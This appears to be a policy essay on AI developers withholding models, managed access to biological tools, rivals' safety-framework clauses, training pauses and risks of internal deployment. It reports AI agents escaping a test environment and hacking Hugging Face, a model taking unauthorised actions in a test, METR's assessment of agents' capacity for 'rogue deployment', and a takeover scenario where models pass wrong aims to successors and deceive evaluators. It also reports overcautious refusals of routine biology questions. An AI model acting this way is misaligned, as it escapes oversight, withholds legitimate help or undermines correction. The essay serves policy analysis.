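Several groups have proposed similar vetting for the tools themselves. The most detailed plan is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published in January by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. It would sort tools into four levels of risk and place fewer requirements on people who use a tool on somebody else's server than on people who download it.

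| Risk of the tool | Who could download it | Who could use it on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

For the simplest check, the provider would require an email address and membership of a suitable institution. For riskier tools, it would confirm the user's identity and look for publications or other links to science. For the riskiest downloads, it would also examine the project's funding or plans. Carter and Butchello argue that server access can increase a tool's use as well as control it, because many biologists lack the computers or programming skills to run a downloaded model.

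Other proposals would control who uses a model or what data it is trained on. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose vetting users in three tiers, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. They argue that filters on a model's output work poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends restricting a narrow class of training data and leaving the vast majority open. Because biological data take money and expertise to produce, controlling them could slow developers who are trying to catch up in a way that withholding a finished chatbot can't.

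Managed access is already in use for some models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to its model GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers and US government partners working on biological defence. Models released only to vetted users still need testing, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that companies' risk evaluations had concentrated on ordinary releases and covered managed-access programmes less consistently.

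Researchers have good reasons to worry about losing access. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over newer ones and those in poorer countries. Small laboratories may be unable to afford servers, lawyers and staff to check applicants. Many journals and funders require authors to share their data and tools openly, so a scientist who restricts a tool may struggle to publish. Some foreign researchers might not trust a platform run by the US government, and one interviewee said scientists might fear funding cuts or intimidation if they had to reveal what they were studying.

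Carter and Butchello partly answer these objections by proposing flexible criteria, human reviewers and free or cheap access. They also accept peer review and replication as legitimate reasons to see a full model. These measures require money that most developers of academic tools don't have. The objections are strongest for low-risk tools, where checks would burden many people to prevent little harm, but the plan leaves most of those tools open.

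Clumsy restrictions on general-purpose models have already annoyed biologists. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes a bioengineer who described daily work with leading models in May 2026 as "one of frustration". The non-profit SecureBio tests models on 542 questions, which it divides into topics to restrict, topics for verified researchers and topics for everyone. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model's score on the questions for everyone rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. The model still failed to help with a large share of them.

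Refused users can easily go elsewhere. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher's test of two Claude models and four open-weight ones on a routine question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the other five answered. An expert colleague gave the best open-weight answers 85%, one of which cost five cents, and gave the older Claude Opus 5 75%. One question graded by one person isn't enough to rank the models, but in this case the refusal prevented no harm and sent a legitimate user to a model whose developer could not monitor its use.

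Controls on specialised tools have a similar weakness, because many are already public. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience judged 13 biological tools to be high-risk, and eight of those are open-source, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Managed access can do little about those eight, so it is mainly useful for future tools that are clearly better than the public ones.

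A tool may not stay exclusive even if its developer never releases it. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild three biological tools, one of them closed-source, when given limited descriptions of the tools, training data and a fixed computing budget. The agents had considerable success with some tools and little with a highly complex one. Some of that success may have come from remembering published code. As agents improve, developers who restrict a tool may also have to withhold the description of how it works, which other scientists need in order to check it.

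## How rival developers respond when one holds back

When a developer has withheld a model, its competitors have variously followed its example, carried on as before or gone after the customers it turned away. Several developers copied OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Anthropic was withholding Claude.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by pressing ahead whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. Companies can also have reasons to hold back, because their own models can harm them and staff, customers or governments may reward caution. Without such reasons, one company's restraint would never change what its rivals do.

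If two companies hold back models within weeks of each other, the second may have copied the first, or the same danger may have alarmed both. Their stated reasons and the order of events help to distinguish these explanations. The second company can only have copied the first if it knew of the first's decision before making its own.

### What company policies say about rivals

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out what abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the company would then take. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute GovAI, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with such a framework referred in some way to other developers' models. The table shows the position as of October 2025.

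| Company | What a rival's model can affect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability | Another developer has reached the capability, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world |
| OpenAI | The safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has such a model without comparable safeguards |
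| Google DeepMind | The security it recommends for a model's weights | Public models with weaker security are about as capable |
| Meta | Whether it rates a model as critically dangerous | The feared catastrophe could happen without this particular model |
| Microsoft | How much danger it thinks a model adds | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already offer the ability |
| Amazon | Whether a model crosses its danger thresholds | Public research or existing tools, which might include other models, already offer the ability |

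Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave detailed reasons. Anthropic argued that lowering its safeguards in that situation would add little risk, and promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI set stricter conditions. It would relax its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they were.

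Anthropic has since changed its policy (in February 2026), and OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Google DeepMind had already dropped a broader sentence in September 2025 saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

The clauses have some logic. If attackers can freely download an equally capable model, a company that keeps strict filters on its own model may stop very few of them while still turning away legitimate users, such as the biologist whose routine question Claude Opus 5.5 refused.

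Williams and colleagues reply that a company can't easily establish that this is the situation. It would have to measure a rival's model, judge safeguards that the rival may keep secret, and then show that weakening its own would not raise the total risk. Companies struggle to measure even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required stronger protection. Competition also gives a company a reason to overestimate its rivals' models and underestimate their safeguards.

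Relaxing safeguards can raise total risk even if the company judges its rival correctly. Attackers may not know the less guarded model exists, or may lack the hardware or skill to run it. They may also get more from two models than from either alone, for example by using one for the steps the other does poorly. Accidents depend on how many people use a model, so a second chatbot that gives dangerous health advice will harm people the first never reached. The case for relaxing safeguards is weakest when the danger is losing control of a model. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second with the same chance roughly doubles the risk.

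Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose each company accepts any new model that adds no more than 5% to the risk that existing models pose. After ten such releases the risk is 63% higher, though nobody has broken the rule. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. A company can avoid it by measuring risk against the level on a fixed date, so that earlier increases still count. Williams and colleagues also describe a faster "race to the bottom", in which one careless developer leads all the others to lower their standards at once. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival would slow such a race but not stop it, because the least careful developer would still set the level that OpenAI compares itself with.

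GLM-5.3 has strong hacking ability and weak safeguards, so it seems to be the kind of model these clauses were written for. But within days of its release, OpenAI announced tighter limits on its newest model, Astra. OpenAI rated Astra more dangerous than any model it had assessed, so it may not have considered GLM-5.3 comparable. The clauses will face a harder test when an open-weight model matches Astra.

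### Anthropic narrows its promise to delay

In February, Anthropic changed its policy on when it would delay a model that might cause a catastrophe. The new policy promised delays as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

Under the earlier clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if another developer lacked equivalent ones. The new promise, as quoted, depends instead on how close the rival is, so Anthropic would no longer be bound by it if a competitor caught up, even a careful one. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead and whether the lead is significant.

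The revised policy keeps the promise where it is most useful, because a developer with a long lead achieves more by holding back. Anthropic had a long lead in building exploits when it withheld Mythos Preview less than two months later. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months is not a significant lead, the promise will seldom apply.

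In July, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that makes a general version of the argument against slowing down alone. The letter, which now has 1,386 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, says each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

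A reader's comment on a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, uses illustrative numbers to explain why a developer might not stop alone. Suppose Anthropic believes that the arrival of very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. By that estimate, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. However, a rival equally confident in itself could make the same argument, and the calculation leaves out any effect that Anthropic's presence has on the speed of the race.

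Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the companies for the competitive pressure they complain about. He told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. This criticism is fairer to the industry as a whole than to Anthropic alone, because Amodei has called for some regulation since at least 2023 and publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI. Still, a promise that a company can rewrite when competition increases gives the public little protection when it is most needed.

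### Imitation or a shared alarm?

In the summer and autumn of 2026 several developers slowed down or limited access to their models. They described their reasons as follows.

| Date | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slows the development and release of Astra | Its own framework requires this for a model that may have "critical" hacking ability |
| 14 August | Z.ai delays GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks | Security assessments and stronger safeguards |
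| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | Its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and Astra's abilities |
| 1 September | OpenAI limits access to Astra's strongest hacking tools | It now rates Astra's hacking ability as critical |
| About 1 September | Anthropic reveals that it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents reported in July, at least one involving its own model |

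OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's restraint in April, when it put GPT-5.5 on general sale. OpenAI's own safety framework, first published in 2023, long before Project Glasswing, can explain both that release and its later caution over Astra. Under the framework, a model reaches the critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.5 and its other models before Astra, including GPT-5.6 Sol, below that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards.

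OpenAI's treatment of Astra resembles Anthropic's later arrangement, in which the public gets a guarded model while vetted users get fewer limits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported a familiar drawback: OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic how to divide access. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the delay to the model's own test results, and any company with a strong hacking model and worries about misuse might arrive at a similar arrangement.

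The training pauses are even weaker evidence of imitation. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Fortune (2026) reported that by 18 August smaller training runs were continuing, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident, Astra and rapid progress in the company's own research as reasons for slowing down.

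Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) then reported that Anthropic had paused some training for several weeks. Anthropic revealed this only after OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI can hardly have been copying it. OpenAI's troubles were public by the end of July and might have influenced Anthropic. But Anthropic had enough reason to pause without OpenAI's influence, because one of its own models had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

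The employees' letter may also have influenced both companies. Nolan writes that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter, which both companies endorsed within hours of publication. Any such influence would still be a kind of response to restraint, because staff at each company could see that their counterparts also wanted to slow down. But OpenAI's incident came first, and Altman attributed the company's pause to that incident.

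Z.ai is the clearest case of a developer borrowing from a rival's scheme, in this case Project Glasswing. Besides giving chosen partners early access, it planned to offer its most sensitive security functions only to verified users, though it acknowledged that it could not control downloaded copies. Z.ai may have had other reasons to appear careful, since the Trump administration was reportedly considering ways to regulate open models.

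### Restraint as a sales opportunity

Z.ai had partly copied the restrictions, but it also competed against them. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, rather than a few closed companies controlling them. Its "Open Source Shield" programme offered to audit selected projects and give their maintainers access to a model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI called the plan a kind of Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics". Another Chinese company, 360, had said in June that its own system for finding flaws was equivalent to Mythos, though nobody had independently verified this.

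Z.ai's argument appealed to a real grievance, because Project Glasswing had left out most open-source maintainers. Z.ai also had a persuasive example in Hugging Face, a legitimate defender that turned to the Chinese company's earlier model GLM-5.2 while investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. According to Axios, it did so after safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. Those overcautious safeguards were on models already on sale, so the case does not show that withholding Mythos Preview sent customers to Z.ai. Better vetting might have kept this customer without making the models available to attackers.

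Neither Z.ai nor 360 built its product simply because Anthropic had withheld one. Z.ai was already improving its models' programming and security skills, and it would probably have released GLM-5.3 even if Mythos Preview had been on general sale. Anthropic's restraint let Z.ai advertise openness as a service to defenders. Outsiders would need Z.ai's internal plans or sales records to know whether this brought a release forward or won many customers.

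Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 is a clearer example of a rival stepping in, though it concerned how a customer could use a model rather than whether to release one. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut back its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, Axios reported. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement still allowed a wide range of military uses.

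Anthropic gained from the dispute too, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. A company can therefore lose one customer through restraint and attract others, although a few days of downloads are weak evidence of lasting income.

### Anthropic's two pauses in November

On 30 November Amodei announced several steps that are easy to confuse. One was release restraint in the strict sense. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. The pause delayed some launches. Amodei added that the company had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

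In the six-week delay, Anthropic put off its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to at least January. Amodei said it would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, or how reliably the model acts as people intend. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress. The model did not yet exist, though some news reports described this as a delay to a release.

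Anthropic promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after each new frontier model finishes training before using it for research on improving later models. It was also moving more than 100 additional staff from its model-building teams to work on alignment, security and safeguards, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

These steps go beyond the plan in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In that plan, the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was giving outside evaluators continuing access to its work. Limits on the speed of progress were to come from coordination between companies and governments. By November, Anthropic was accepting at least a short delay without waiting for its rivals.

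*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The estimate assumes that research and development continue during the delay. Researchers can keep improving their methods on existing models, so the next training run should start from a better position than it would have in November. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low, but even several times that would be far short of six weeks.

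The 14-day rule could matter more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that AI would far surpass humans 37 days later. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Anthropic has called the rule an experiment, so its future is uncertain.

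All these figures come from one forecasting model with very uncertain inputs, so they can't confirm one another. They also can't show whether the delay was worthwhile. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal in those six weeks, that could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. The low estimate is relevant to Amodei's description of the delay as very substantial in such a close race. If research continues so effectively that the delay gives the world only a few extra days, Anthropic probably loses little of its technical lead, though it may still earn income from the next model later than planned.

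Competition also limits how much a longer pause could achieve. If rivals keep working at the same speed, a company that pauses can delay the first dangerous model by no more than its lead over the next company, however long it pauses.

Some observers thought the steps were far too small. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to a driver slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 near a cliff in thick fog. One sceptical commenter on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had merely reached the point in its normal cycle when it would use its computing power to refine models it had already pretrained. The question was reasonable because METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outside evaluators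 with enough access could settle it by checking Anthropic's internal schedule and computing records.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, on the day it announced the delay. This is poor evidence that investors reward restraint, because the shares had begun trading only 11 days earlier and unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated over the weekend. Some investors may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic expected its next AI model to be very powerful. In Ding's model of public warnings, a rival could draw the same conclusion and speed up.

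It is too early to know how rivals will respond to Anthropic's delay. Within two days, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discussed a plan from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for developers to agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such an agreement is different from OpenAI matching Anthropic's delay on its own.

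### Testing the "Race to the Top"

Anthropic's founders had a more hopeful theory of competition, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In this theory, a leading company that adopts a responsible practice attracts staff and customers, and its rivals adopt the practice to keep up. Amodei recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few did, those companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. Amodei believes something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

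The mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused in August. But this is an outsider's judgement, and it concerns a pause that followed OpenAI's own incident. Amodei has a strong interest in the theory, and his essay names no practice, company or date that would let others check his account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about a practice because they think they should, and so give its rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

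Safety frameworks provide a better test because they have publication dates. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI released a first version later that year, and Google followed in May 2024. By October 2025, 13 organisations had one. Amodei's theory predicts this pattern, but governments also deserve some of the credit, because many companies promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks.

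The same documents suggest that exceptions to restraint can also spread. Anthropic's first framework allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. In October 2024 it adopted the much broader clause about rivals without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon referred to other developers or existing tools in the frameworks they published in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April. This order doesn't prove that any of them copied Anthropic's exceptions, just as the order in which the frameworks first appeared doesn't prove that they copied its framework. But if Anthropic is credited with the spread of the frameworks, it may also have helped to spread the exceptions.

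Amodei acknowledges a further drawback to the theory. A company at the front has more influence over others, but its position also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices, and thinks even the best current practices fall far short. Amodei concedes that a company can still have some influence from behind. Staying in front is therefore justified only if the extra influence is worth the extra speed, and Amodei does not attempt to measure either.

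Practices that take little effort are a poor test of the theory, because a rival may adopt them for publicity or convenience. The pause in general releases and the 14-day rule are better tests because both slow Anthropic down. The theory would gain support if a rival adopted either one without a legal duty or an accident of its own, and its internal messages or accounts from departing recruits showed that Anthropic's example was the reason. It would lose support if rivals used the pause to win Anthropic's customers and lost no more staff than before, or if Anthropic dropped the 14-day rule because nobody else had joined it.

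## The risks of keeping a strong model inside the company

Release restraint doesn't limit what a company does with a model its customers can't use, but Anthropic's 14-day rule does. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post by an author at the AI Futures Project, argues that restraint can do harm if internal use continues as before.

According to the post, a company that withholds a model still uses it to build a more capable one. If the withheld model has aims that its developers did not intend, it may pass them on to its successor, and a safety check just before the successor's release would come too late. Meanwhile, the public and most officials don't know how far AI has advanced, and power becomes concentrated among the few people who control the strongest model. The post concludes that a developer should not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal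 use.

In the project's scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 takes over all of a company's AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor with the wrong aims. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to that successor. Humanity dies in 2030, long after the last chance to intervene. The author worries mainly about catastrophes like this one, or about a small group seizing extreme power, rather than about the risk of ordinary hacking that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

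### How companies use unreleased models

Companies use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to company documents cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Anthropic also appears to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 internally before release, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and 15 weeks before the public first got access to Fable 5, a related model with safeguards.

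These models do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI says it has met its goal of an automated research intern by September 2026, and it is aiming for a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

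The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had recently grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

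However, none of this internal use depends on withholding the model. OpenAI used GPT-5.5 internally before putting it on general sale, and its researchers could keep using it afterwards. Withholding a model might increase internal use somewhat, because chips that don't serve customers can run experiments, but it also reduces the income that pays for chips. Most of the danger from internal use therefore exists whether or not the company releases the model, and withholding it adds only a little.

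### Could a flawed model shape its successor?

The claim about inherited aims matters most once AI does nearly all the research. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". People still made the main decisions in October 2026, so a model had less opportunity to shape its successor than Agent-4 has in the scenario.

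Internal models can cause trouble well before that point. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR calls it a "rogue deployment" when AI agents operate without any person knowing about it or allowing it. It examined whether agents inside the companies had the ability to start one, a motive for doing so and a chance to do it. It judged that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected this to become substantially easier within months.

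Neither assessment found a model passing unwanted aims to its successor, so the evidence that this happens is still mostly theoretical. According to the post, a company might still fail to stop a dangerous successor at release, because the successor could appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Competition would also push the company to release it anyway, and it might escape or be stolen. If this is right, the most useful check comes before a company lets a model do research. Releasing that model to the public sooner would not provide this check unless outsiders found its unwanted aims and the company then stopped using it.

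### What outsiders learn, and when

People who see only released models may misjudge the speed of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration only slightly, from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times, but made the single-jump explanation much harder to defend.

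The gap may also widen for commercial reasons. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while 20% expected public release. One thought companies would use their best models to train cheaper ones and sell those, partly to stop rivals from distilling the best models. Others expected commercial pressure, leaks and boasting to make such capabilities public.

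Most legal duties begin with release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) traces this approach to ordinary products such as cars, whose main danger is to the customer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on a frontier model's catastrophic risks before they release it, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from the start of 2027. SB 53 also requires these developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency office, but the public can't see the summaries.

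Pistillo finds it unsettled whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The act applies to systems that a provider puts into service, which could include systems it uses internally. But it exempts systems made solely for scientific research, and it also exempts research on a system before it goes on the market. A company using a model to improve its next product might claim either exemption.

A company can withhold a model without hiding it, though. Anthropic didn't let the public use Mythos Preview, but it announced the model with a technical report of more than 200 pages, and the announcement changed American policy. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the Trump administration had favoured light regulation until then. On 2 June it ordered a new body to coordinate federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release.

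The argument about late learning is therefore much stronger against secret models than against announced ones. It still has some force against announced models, because users discover things that the developer's report leaves out. The post's author also guesses that schemes like Project Glasswing provide few of the benefits of full release, such as outside research and wider public understanding. After April, officials focused mainly on hacking and much less on the automation of AI research.

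### Power in few hands

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the evaluation company Apollo Research, warns that a company could use internal AI to gain power without outsiders noticing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a company has a very capable model study detailed records of its users' behaviour and emotional responses to make a product more engaging. Regulators would worry if the company offered this service to others, but they might never learn of its own internal use.

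So far, close competition between Anthropic and OpenAI has limited this power. But a lead becomes more valuable as research accelerates. If a company is progressing twice as fast as before, a five-month lead represents as much progress as ten months used to.

Public release would reduce a company's advantage over its customers but not end it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, roughly estimates that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Access to the same model is worth much less to someone who can't afford to run thousands of copies.

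### What the post concedes

The post accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because society also learns about risks by living with successive models, and a large jump in capability after a long delay could catch it unprepared. The post argues that delay is probably harmful over longer periods, though the case is not conclusive.

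According to the author, "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release is that rivals can use the model for their own research or distil it, which speeds up the whole field and shortens the leader's lead. The author guesses that the benefits of release are still larger. Z.ai's progress offers some support for this guess, since the restriction on Mythos Preview seems to have done little to delay Z.ai.

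A company can also try to block such uses of a public model. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic sent requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model without telling the user. The Stimson Center reports that researchers objected, and that the company apologised and made the switch visible two days later.

Lastly, the author concedes that delaying release may be a step towards delaying development or internal use. Anthropic's behaviour since then is consistent with this, because by the end of November it was limiting training and internal use as well as releases. But the same worries could have led to all three limits without the limits on releases making the other two easier.

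The author tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because it posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. But the author gives little weight to attacks that fall short of a catastrophe, or to the repairs that partners made in the meantime. A reader who cares about these could accept the whole argument about internal use and still favour restricting the model for a few months.

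### Who is left out

Restricted release also treats outsiders unequally. Small firms, most open-source maintainers and most countries had no access to Mythos Preview, while some of the largest technology companies did. The Stimson Center objects that such restrictions let a few companies and US agencies decide who benefits from AI. It also objects that they divert money and attention from making computer systems more resilient. The administration had proposed cutting the budget of the cybersecurity agency CISA by $700 million for 2027.

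Unequal access to the model matters less for a firm that runs only standard software, because the firm receives Microsoft's or Mozilla's repairs without using the model itself. A hospital with specialised equipment, or a maintainer whose project no partner company uses, benefits much less from these repairs.

The usual reply is that a developer can widen access in steps, as Anthropic did by adding partners in June and then releasing Fable 5. The Stimson Center itself accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. But Fable 5's safeguards blocked the hacking capabilities that small defenders had lacked, so they still had to pass vetting to get them.

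Users can also lose access to a model that someone else controls, as they did in June. According to the Stimson Center, the government banned foreign users after Amazon told the White House about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew both Fable and Mythos because the ban was too complicated to apply. This gave other countries reason to conclude that relying on American models was risky.

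### Partial remedies

Developers can reduce these costs without a general release, but each remedy deals with only some of them.

| Remedy | Outsiders learn late | Flaws reach the next model | Power in few hands | Unequal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access in steps | Reduces | Little effect | Reduces somewhat | Reduces |
| Public reports on unreleased models | Reduces, if accurate | Little direct effect | Makes it more visible | No effect |
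| Evaluators inside the company | Reduces | May catch some | Makes it more visible | No effect |
| Waiting period before research use | No effect alone | Gives time to catch some | Reduces slightly | No effect alone |

Public reports on internal models can rest on weak evidence. Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover its internal models, and in May METR (2026) reviewed the February edition's section on automated research. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and poorly framed. METR judged the next edition more favorably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers would probably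 not have discovered either problem from the reports alone.

Evaluators inside a company can check what it leaves out of its reports. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in its offices. Anthropic can't veto their publications but can require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, who devised the scale of release levels and now heads policy at Hugging Face, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

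METR's study of Anthropic's research shows the limits of outside review. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models was restricted. The public therefore has METR's conclusion, which is valuable, but must take much of the reasoning on trust.

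Evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. METR let participants in its four-company study withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their private information. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor central to its assessment. A legal right of access would reduce this dependence, which voluntary arrangements can't eliminate.

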